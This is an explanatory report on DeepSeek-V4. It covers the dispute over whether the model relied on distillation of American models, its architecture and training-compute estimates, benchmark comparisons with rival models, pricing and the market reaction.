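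The closest thing to inside reporting was Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), published six weeks after The Decoder's article. It cited people familiar with the matter, who said the three rivals had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. A follow-up in the London newspaper City AM, *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, tied this effort to the market shock of January 2025.

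The competitors were cooperating to make further distillation harder. V4 came out less than three weeks later, but their cooperation isn't evidence that they were preparing for V4 in particular. By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax and Moonshot had used Claude far more than DeepSeek had, and sharing information about suspicious accounts would not weaken a model that DeepSeek had already trained. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made the same complaint in a memo on 23 April, the day before the launch.

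### Did V4 rely on American models?

The official had said that V4 likely relied on distillation. Showing that DeepSeek collected answers from American models is much easier than showing what it did with them.

The evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is fairly strong. Both companies identified DeepSeek's staff from activity on their own systems, and they described similar methods. Neither published the underlying records, and both compete with DeepSeek, so outsiders have to take the attribution partly on trust. Toner, who has no competing product, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models.

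Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, responded to Anthropic's figures the next day in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He wrote that 150,000 exchanges barely amounted to a serious experiment and would have a "negligible impact" on V4 or whichever model they were for. He suspected that a small team had made them without most of DeepSeek knowing.

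Lambert roughly estimates that if each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the other two companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, together collected 150 to 400 billion, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 to 4 billion. For comparison, post-training for Olmo 3, a model far smaller than V4-Pro, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers.

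Volume is a crude measure, as Lambert says. Mahmood believes that DeepSeek needed only a few accounts and a few thousand samples when it distilled OpenAI's models for R1. If so few examples could help a model start to reason, 150,000 well-chosen ones might be very useful. But by 2026 DeepSeek could generate such examples with R1 and its successors, which probably made Claude's less valuable to it.

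In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to do some of this scoring against written criteria, which matches how Reuters had described distillation. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek connected Claude to a live training run, given how widely it had scattered the requests. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the new model's own attempts, which another model cannot supply. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he added that models make messy graders and that the strongest ones cost too much to use this way.

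The counts also have gaps, and these could hide either more distillation or less:

- Anthropic counted only the traffic that it caught and could attribute. DeepSeek may have made other requests that went unnoticed, and OpenAI's published accusations came without a comparable total.
- Without dates, the exchanges can't be assigned to V4. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and could have collected them for that model.
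- A company can collect data and then not use it. Lambert notes that answers from a stronger teacher sometimes make the student worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

DeepSeek's V4 technical report adds to the confusion by using the word "distillation" for a part of post-training in which V4 learns from specialist models that DeepSeek trained itself. This is ordinary practice and not an admission of copying Claude or GPT. It doesn't rule out the use of data from American models, though, because a specialist could have learned partly from such data before it taught V4.

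Cases like that make "relied on" hard to define. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to produce data for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs a huge number of documents through the small model and trains a new model on the output. Lambert asks whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT. Under a strict reading it would, even though GPT was never used to teach it to answer questions.

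Mahmood argues more broadly that Chinese AI is "largely founded" on distillation. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, and he thinks independent work would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But one would also expect a steady gap if Chinese laboratories read the same research and had fewer chips. He concedes in the same testimony that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds them up. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason that China keeps pace. She explains that it can shorten or replace some steps in building a model, but that copying a model wholesale would require stealing its weights.

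The US government took a much stronger position on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The models the agencies listed included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. According to RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026), the most serious accusations concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

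This matters for V4 because the period covers the months when DeepSeek must have built it, and because the agencies may have seen intelligence that Toner and Lambert had not. It also extends the accusation to Gemini, which Google's own report did not do. But the totals are for six companies together, and "billions of tokens" could mean a lot of training data or fairly little. DeepSeek probably used some American output in V4's post-training, since its staff had gone to such trouble to get it. Nobody has publicly shown that V4 would have been much worse without it, and DeepSeek has not published its training data.

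### Replies from China and from critics

DeepSeek has said very little. Neither it nor its parent, High-Flyer, immediately responded when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. After the September advisory, The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* found no public rebuttal of its specific claims from any of the six companies. It's hard to read much into this, because a company with a good defence might still prefer to stay out of a dispute between two governments.

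The Chinese government answered for the companies in general terms. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) dismissed the accusations as lacking evidence and applying a double standard. The ministry pointed out how quickly Chinese models follow American ones, implying that they could not be copies. Mahmood had used almost the same fact to argue the opposite. The speed is weak evidence against copying, since MiniMax, according to Anthropic, quickly switched to a new Claude model. In September the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry's Mao Ning credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. Neither ministry disputed the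 agencies' account of how the companies had gained access.

The charge of a double standard has support in the United States too. When OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in January 2025, the technology site Engadget ran the story under the headline *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. American laboratories trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, and many of the owners are suing them. The laboratories also distil each other. The official's list of victims includes Elon Musk's company xAI, yet when OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court this year whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly," in an exchange that Lambert quotes.

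The Commerce Ministry also said that American companies distil Chinese models. Lambert confirms at least one case, in which much of the post-training data for Nvidia's Nemotron models came from Chinese open-weight models. The practices are only partly comparable, because Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models from their models' answers, while a developer who publishes weights under a permissive licence, as DeepSeek did with V4, has already given others permission to use them.

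Even so, Toner says that breaking such a rule is normally a breach of contract, and The Next Web notes that distillation is not obviously illegal. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic had cited only its terms of service and regional restrictions. Lambert would drop the phrase "distillation attack". He would use "abuse" for the false identities and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning, which he objects to. He says nearly everyone in the field trains on other models' answers.

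## How does DeepSeek-V4 work, and how much computing did its training take?

DeepSeek designed V4 to handle very long texts efficiently. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, gives the size of both models and the amount of text they were trained on. Those numbers can be used to estimate how much computation the training took, and then how many chips DeepSeek would have needed. The estimate can show whether the several thousand Blackwells in The Information's account were a plausible number for the job, though it can't identify which chips DeepSeek used.

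Like nearly all large language models, V4 is a transformer, which passes each token through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token by itself. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each of roughly 128,000 tokens that could come next.

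| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Numbers that represent one token | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Routed experts in each layer | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token in each layer | 6 | 6 |
| Tokens of pre-training text | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |

These are the settings of the April preview. The August version of Pro builds on the same structure, according to SemiAnalysis.

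### Mixture of experts

In V4, the feed-forward step is a mixture of experts. Each layer of V4-Pro contains 384 small networks called routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the routed experts for each token and sends the token to the six with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and adds the shared expert's output. The next layer repeats the process with its own experts.

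V4-Pro has 23,424 routed experts across its 61 layers. Each expert has about 66 million parameters, and together they hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses only 366 of these experts, which is why the model uses just 49 billion parameters per token.

If the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek addresses this with a method from its previous generation of models, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The router adds a small bias to each expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias doesn't affect the weight given to the chosen experts' outputs.

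V4 keeps this method except in its first three layers, where a fixed formula picks the experts based on the token's identity rather than learned scores.

### Attention over a million tokens

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token and takes in more information from those that match best. For each earlier token, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. NVIDIA points out that this growth is a particular problem for agents, which keep instructions, code, tool results and their own earlier reasoning throughout a long job.

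V4 uses two designs to reduce the number of entries each token attends to. The designs alternate through most of the model's layers.

Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) has three steps:

1. The model merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. The merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns during training how to set the weights. Each entry also draws on the four tokens before its own group, so neighbouring groups overlap. A text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries.
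2. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each entry a quick score for its relevance to the current token.
3. The model keeps the entries with the highest scores, 512 in Flash or 1,024 in Pro, and carries out full attention on those alone.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro therefore attends closely to only about 0.4 percent of the merged entries, or roughly 4,000 tokens' worth. V3.2 also selected what to attend to, but it scored every token separately. Merging the tokens first cuts the scoring by a factor of four.

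Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries. The model can attend to all of these, so HCA skips the selection step. HCA layers cover the entire text coarsely, while CSA layers cover selected parts in finer detail.

With compression alone, a token could use only the groups that are complete before it, so it would miss its closest neighbours, which are often the most relevant. Both designs therefore also attend to the latest 128 tokens without compression.

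DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens in the context window, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations that V3.2 needs to produce one more token, and 10 percent of the cache memory. Flash needs 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the cache memory. The actual gain in speed depends on the chip and the software.

They also apply only to very long texts. With a short prompt, attention takes little computation, so there is little to save, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2. V4-Pro should therefore need about a third more computation than V3.2 to answer a brief question.

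### Keeping the training stable

Pre-training V4-Pro took at least 350,000 updates to the weights, each based on up to 94.4 million tokens. DeepSeek had reported that it never needed to return to an earlier saved copy of the model while pre-training V3, but with V4 it met "notable instability challenges", in which the model's prediction error suddenly jumped.

Some of V4's design is meant to prevent this. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to a running record of the token. V4 keeps four such records in parallel and learns how to mix them between layers, which gives it more flexibility. Unrestricted mixing can amplify the numbers slightly at each layer, and the effect compounds over 61 layers. DeepSeek prevents this amplification by constraining the table of mixing weights so that no weight is negative and every row and column adds up to one. It calls this design "manifold-constrained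 hyper-connections".

DeepSeek also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors on a batch of text into changes to its weights. It trains most of the model with Muon, which treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. DeepSeek credits Muon with faster learning and better stability.

Some jumps remained despite these measures. DeepSeek traced them to extremely large values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and found two remedies. One limits the size of certain values inside each expert. The other, "anticipatory routing", chooses experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, so that a sudden change in the model doesn't immediately change the routing too. This slows training by about 20 percent, so the software uses it only after a jump. It goes back a short way in training, switches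 anticipatory routing on, and later switches it off. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

### Post-training and on-policy distillation

For V4's post-training, DeepSeek first trained a set of specialist models in fields including mathematics, coding, work as an agent and following instructions. Each started from the same pre-trained model, was trained on good examples from its field, and then went through reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, which is why users can choose between a quick answer and a slower one with more reasoning.

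A program is easy to score because it either passes its tests or fails them. For answers that are harder to score, such as essays, DeepSeek had the model grade them against written criteria and trained it to grade better at the same time. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, V4 did this work itself, so DeepSeek had much less need for Claude as a regular grader. Claude could still have helped to write the criteria or train an early version of the grader.

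DeepSeek then combined the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, with more than ten of them as teachers and the final model as the student. The student writes an answer, and at each position in it, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers, including their mistakes. If it only copied a teacher's finished answers, it would get little practice at recovering from errors that the teacher never makes.

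DeepSeek writes the quantity that training tries to minimise as:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student with weights θ, π_Eᵢ is the teacher numbered i, and wᵢ is the importance DeepSeek gives to that teacher. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At a single position in the answer it is:

D_KL = Σᵥ π_θ(v) · log( π_θ(v) / π_E(v) )

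For each possible next token v in the vocabulary, the formula multiplies the student's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, then adds up the results. The total is zero when the student and teacher give every token the same probability.

This is the "reverse" form because it weights each word by the student's probability. Suppose the student gives a word a 50 percent chance and the teacher gives it 1 percent. That word adds about 1.96 to the total, a heavy penalty. If the student gives it 1 percent and the teacher 50, the word adds close to zero. The student therefore learns mainly to avoid output that the teacher rates as unlikely, and is under less pressure to reproduce everything the teacher might produce. This suits a model with many teachers, since it can follow the mathematics specialist on a proof and the coding specialist on a program.

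Many developers save effort by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this makes training noisy and often unstable, so it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Storing 128,000 probabilities per position would take far too much space, so DeepSeek saves the numbers that go into the teacher's output layer and later runs them through that layer to recover the probabilities.

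That step requires the teacher's weights, so DeepSeek could do it with its own models but not with Claude or GPT, whose weights it doesn't have. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI gets back text, but not the full table of probabilities behind each word. DeepSeek had passed skills between its own models before, when it used R1 to improve V3's reasoning. Any output from American models would have had to enter V4 another way, such as through the specialists' training examples.

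### How much computation did the training take?

A common rule for estimating the computation in pre-training is:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. As a token passes through the model, each active parameter is used in two arithmetic operations (FLOPs), a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how to change the weights takes about four more per active parameter.

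| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3, mostly because DeepSeek more than doubled the amount of text. Flash took about a quarter less than V3. Both totals are well below those of the largest American models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over ten times V4-Pro's total.

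The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step. For V3's design, these make up 10 to 15 percent of the work on short sequences and 69 percent at 64,000 tokens, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software. They add much less to V4's computation because of its compression. By a rough count from its published settings, attention adds about a sixth to V4-Pro's computation at 64,000 tokens and about doubles it at a million. DeepSeek started training with sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, but it did not publish how many tokens it used at each length. The total for V4-Pro is probably somewhat above 10²⁵.

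It also excludes work that DeepSeek had to repeat after a rollback, experiments before the final run, and any failed runs. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article from the week of the launch, cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025.

The estimate also excludes post-training, which took only 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. V4's post-training must have been far larger, because it included training more than ten specialist models and reinforcement learning on very long texts. DeepSeek could have done it on different chips.

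### How many chips would that need?

The number of chips needed depends on how fast each one works and how long the training lasts. A B200 can perform at most 2.5 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*. No training run gets near those speeds, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of the peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. Unemployment Labs assumed 35 percent when it used the same rule to estimate the size of V4's training runs.

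Each chip delivers 875 trillion operations a second at 35 percent of its 16-bit peak of 2.5 quadrillion. Dividing V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ training operations by that rate gives about 11 billion seconds of work for a single chip, or roughly 350 years. DeepSeek would need about 2,140 chips to finish in 60 days, or about 1,430 to finish in 90 days.

Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Operations per second for each chip | Chips for a 60-day run | Chips for a 90-day run |
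|---|---|---|
| 500 trillion (B200 at 20 percent of its 16-bit peak) | 3,740 | 2,500 |
| 875 trillion (B200 at 35 percent of its 16-bit peak) | 2,140 | 1,430 |
| 1,048 trillion (measured on GB200 with V3's design) | 1,790 | 1,190 |
| 1,750 trillion (B200 at 35 percent of its 8-bit peak) | 1,070 | 710 |
| 343 trillion (H800 at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3) | 5,460 | 3,640 |

The estimate changes by a factor of two depending on whether it uses a chip's 16-bit or 8-bit peak speed. V3's record suggests that assuming 35 percent of the peak is realistic for 16-bit but too optimistic for 8-bit, even though DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and reused its 8-bit training software for V4. DeepSeek disclosed that V3's pre-training took 2.664 million hours of H800 time, which works out at 343 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is about 35 percent of the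 H800's 16-bit peak and 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. On Blackwell, the Megatron Core paper's 1,048 trillion operations a second on a GB200 came from 8-bit training but is only 21 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak.

Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips over two to three months, with a full range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The best estimate matches the 16-bit calculation for a run of about two months but is higher than the calculation gives for three. The low end of the full range is close to the result for a 90-day run with 8-bit numbers. A 60-day run on 6,000 chips would mean that DeepSeek averaged only an eighth of the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

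Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 chips over six to eight weeks, within a range of 250 to 4,500. This estimate is harder to reproduce, because at 875 trillion operations a second per chip, Flash would need only about 600 to 800 chips. Lower efficiency could explain the difference, as a smaller model might use its chips less efficiently, but the wide range is a better guide than the best estimate.

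Unemployment Labs checked its method on V3 and estimated 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. The method assumes 35 percent utilisation, which is almost exactly what V3 achieved, so the check confirms the arithmetic but not that DeepSeek did equally well with a new design on new chips. DeepSeek trained V4 with four parallel records per token, a new optimiser and a router that sometimes slowed everything down by a fifth, all of which could have lowered utilisation. It had also had another year to improve its software, which could have raised it.

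The best estimates for the two models add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips if DeepSeek trained both at the same time, or fewer if it reused some chips. This fits The Information's "several thousand", but the agreement is weak evidence because any leading model of this size would need thousands of chips. Unemployment Labs uses a price of roughly $70,000 per chip. At that price, the chips for V4-Pro would cost $140 million to $175 million.

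These Blackwell counts all assume that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, so they can't prove that it did. Hopper chips could also have done the training. At V3's training speed, V4-Pro would take about 7.9 million H800 hours, which is a little over five months on the 2,048 chips that trained V3, or two months on 5,500. At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek used for V3, this would cost about $16 million. ChinaTalk assumed at the launch that DeepSeek had been "stuck using old Hoppers", and the model's size is consistent with that.

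The case that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips depends instead on traces that Unemployment Labs found in the published weights. The traces show which chips generated V4's random starting values, a step that takes a tiny fraction of the time that training does. For its chip counts, Unemployment Labs also assumes that DeepSeek trained each model on the same hardware that generated its starting values.

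## How did V4 compare with rival models, and how did markets react?

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it was among the best open-weights models and cost far less per token than the leading American models. DeepSeek estimated that it was about three to six months behind those models, while US government testers estimated about eight. Chinese technology shares moved sharply on the news, but there was no repeat of the worldwide sell-off of January 2025.

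### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting against three American models and two open-weight Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. The table gives some results from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, and a dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

| Test | What the model has to do | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
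|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | Recall short facts | 57.9 | 45.3 | 75.6 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90.1 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions in many subjects | 37.7 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 34.7 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Solve problems from a school mathematics tournament | 95.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
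| Apex | Solve exceptionally hard contest mathematics | 38.3 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 34.5 | 24.0 | 11.5 |
| Codeforces | Solve programming contest problems | 3206 | 3168 | 3052 | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in Python projects | 80.6 | – | 80.6 | 80.8 | 80.2 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make longer, harder changes to software | 55.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs by typing commands into a computer | 67.9 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
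| MRCR | Find one of several similar passages in a million tokens | 83.5 | – | 76.3 | 92.9 | – | – |
| CorpusQA | Answer questions that draw on a million tokens of documents | 62.0 | – | 53.8 | 71.7 | – | – |

V4-Pro came first on only three of the 22 tests in DeepSeek's full comparison, all of them in contest mathematics or programming. For the Codeforces rating, DeepSeek had the model write 32 solutions to each of 114 problems, drew ten at random as its submissions, and scored them against the human entrants' results. DeepSeek says V4-Pro would rank 23rd among humans on the site. The problems come from contests held between May and November 2025, so V4 and its rivals may have seen some of them in training.

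The January forecast that V4 would be strong at coding was therefore right about coding contests. As an agent working on real software, V4-Pro was roughly level with the others. On SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had stopped reporting in February, the four models with a score were within 0.6 points of each other. On SWE-bench Pro, V4-Pro did worse than both Chinese rivals.

V4-Pro beat the other open models by nearly 20 points on factual recall but scored almost 18 points below Gemini. V4-Flash scored only 34.1 on the same test, as expected, since it has less than a fifth of Pro's parameters to store facts in. Flash reasoned almost as well as Pro, scoring 94.8 on the mathematics tournament, but scored 11 points lower than Pro on Terminal-Bench.

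V4's best scores depend on long reasoning. With reasoning turned off, V4-Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam drops from 37.7 to 7.7. Long reasoning also costs users more, because they pay for the tokens the model writes while it reasons.

V4-Pro can use its million-token window, but it retrieved passages reliably only up to about 128,000 tokens and less well beyond that. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at the full length and trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by about nine points on both tests. DeepSeek left GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its requests.

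DeepSeek also ran internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. On 30 programming tasks from its engineers' work, V4-Pro passed 67 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70 percent, a difference of one task. On 30 office tasks in Chinese, human graders who didn't know which model was which rated V4-Pro at least as good as Opus 4.6 in 63 percent of comparisons. Of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers surveyed, 52 percent said V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model and another 39 percent leaned that way. Respondents complained of trivial mistakes and overthinking.

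DeepSeek said V4-Pro reasoned better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated its lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". Epoch AI's release dates support this estimate. When V4 launched, the two models DeepSeek ranked below V4-Pro were four to five months old, and the two it ranked above were about two months old. But the comparison leaves out Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before V4.

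### Independent tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US government from within the Commerce Department. On 1 May it reported that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5, from August 2025. It was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. These are most of its results, again in percentages except for the last row:

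| Test | What the model has to do | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a command-line program in another language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Work out the rule behind abstract puzzles | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in Python projects | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
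| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and research-level science problems | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Combined score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In CAISI's version the students are AI models, and the chance p that a model solves a task is:

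p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. If V4-Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

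CAISI took sensible precautions, given that a US agency might be glad to find a Chinese model lagging. It committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Its weighting is more open to objection. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, two of which, hacking and abstract reasoning, contained only one test each. V4-Pro did badly on both, and each counted as much as mathematics, where it matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests. A different but equally reasonable weighting would probably have produced a shorter lag.

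V4-Pro also did better on familiar public tests than on the two that CAISI describes as held out, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set. DeepSeek may have tuned the model towards well-known tests, or the answers may have leaked into its training data. Neither would fully explain the results, because V4-Pro was also weak on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public training site. It may just be worse at those kinds of work.

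Token limits could also explain some of the difference. CAISI capped how many tokens a model could use on each SWE-bench task, and V4-Pro scored about seven points lower there than in DeepSeek's own test, while Opus 4.6 lost only two. A model that produces long reasoning would lose more points under such a cap.

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reported on launch day that V4 reasons at great length. V4-Pro generated 190 million tokens on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and V4-Flash generated 240 million. Pro scored 52, up from 42 for V3.2 but behind Kimi K2.6 at 54. It led the open models on GDPval-AA, which compares models on realistic office work. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V4-Pro beat Kimi on 15 of the 19 tests for which both had scores.

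Artificial Analysis also found that when V4-Pro couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 94 percent of the time. For Flash, the figure was 96 percent. V4-Pro still gives fewer wrong answers overall than V3.2 because it gets more questions right. This weakness is most serious for people who use the model without a search engine.

Epoch AI's broader figures fall between DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its capabilities index, while the best open-weights models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Kimi K2.6, V4-Pro's closest rival, scored 151.6 on the same index, between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.2 (153.7). That would put Kimi four to eight months behind, though the margins of error are wide enough to cover both GPT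 scores. A lag of five to eight months seems a fair estimate for V4-Pro, longer for hacking and shorter for mathematics.

These tests measure what V4 can do and provide little evidence about whether it refuses dangerous requests. The hacking result is the most relevant to safety, since anyone can download V4's weights and remove whatever refusals DeepSeek trained into it. V4-Pro solved less than half as many of the hacking puzzles as GPT-5.5, so it added little to what a capable attacker could already get by paying for an American model, as long as the American company didn't detect the misuse.

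### Prices

Willison compared V4's launch prices with those of the American models on sale that week, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $0.75 | $4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.20 | $1.25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 |

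V4-Flash was cheaper than even the smallest American models. V4-Pro's output cost about a seventh of Opus 4.7's and less than an eighth of GPT-5.5's, but it was only slightly cheaper than Kimi's, which cost $4 per million tokens. Gordon (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers had all been raising prices as demand exceeded their computing power.

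Per-token prices understate the cost of running a model that uses a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis paid $1,071 to run its whole index on V4-Pro and $4,811 on Opus 4.7, which is about 4.5 times as much, compared with a sevenfold difference in per-token prices. Kimi K2.6 cost $948 and scored higher than V4-Pro. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had cost $71, about a fifteenth as much as V4-Pro. Flash was better value than Pro, costing $113 and scoring 47.

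The comparison that matters most to a buyer is between V4-Pro and an American model of similar ability. CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini, the only one that qualified. For tasks that both models solved, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. That saving is useful but far smaller than a factor of seven. Much of the gap in the price table comes from comparing V4-Pro with more capable models.

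The Decoder had predicted strong results at very low prices. Flash came close to that prediction, with reasoning scores near those of models that cost many times more. Pro matched it only when compared with the most expensive American models. Pro was strong for an open model, but Kimi was at least as good and cost slightly less, and neither Pro nor Flash was the best model overall.

### The market reaction

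Investors treated V4 mainly as news about Chinese companies. In Hong Kong on 24 April, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose 10 percent and those in its competitor Hua Hong rose 15 percent because traders expected V4 to run on Chinese chips, according to RTHK's *HK stocks edge higher, buoyed by DeepSeek* (2026). SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors. An index of mainland semiconductor shares rose 1.8 percent. The wider market barely moved. The Hang Seng index rose 0.2 percent, and mainland shares fell because of tensions in the Middle East.

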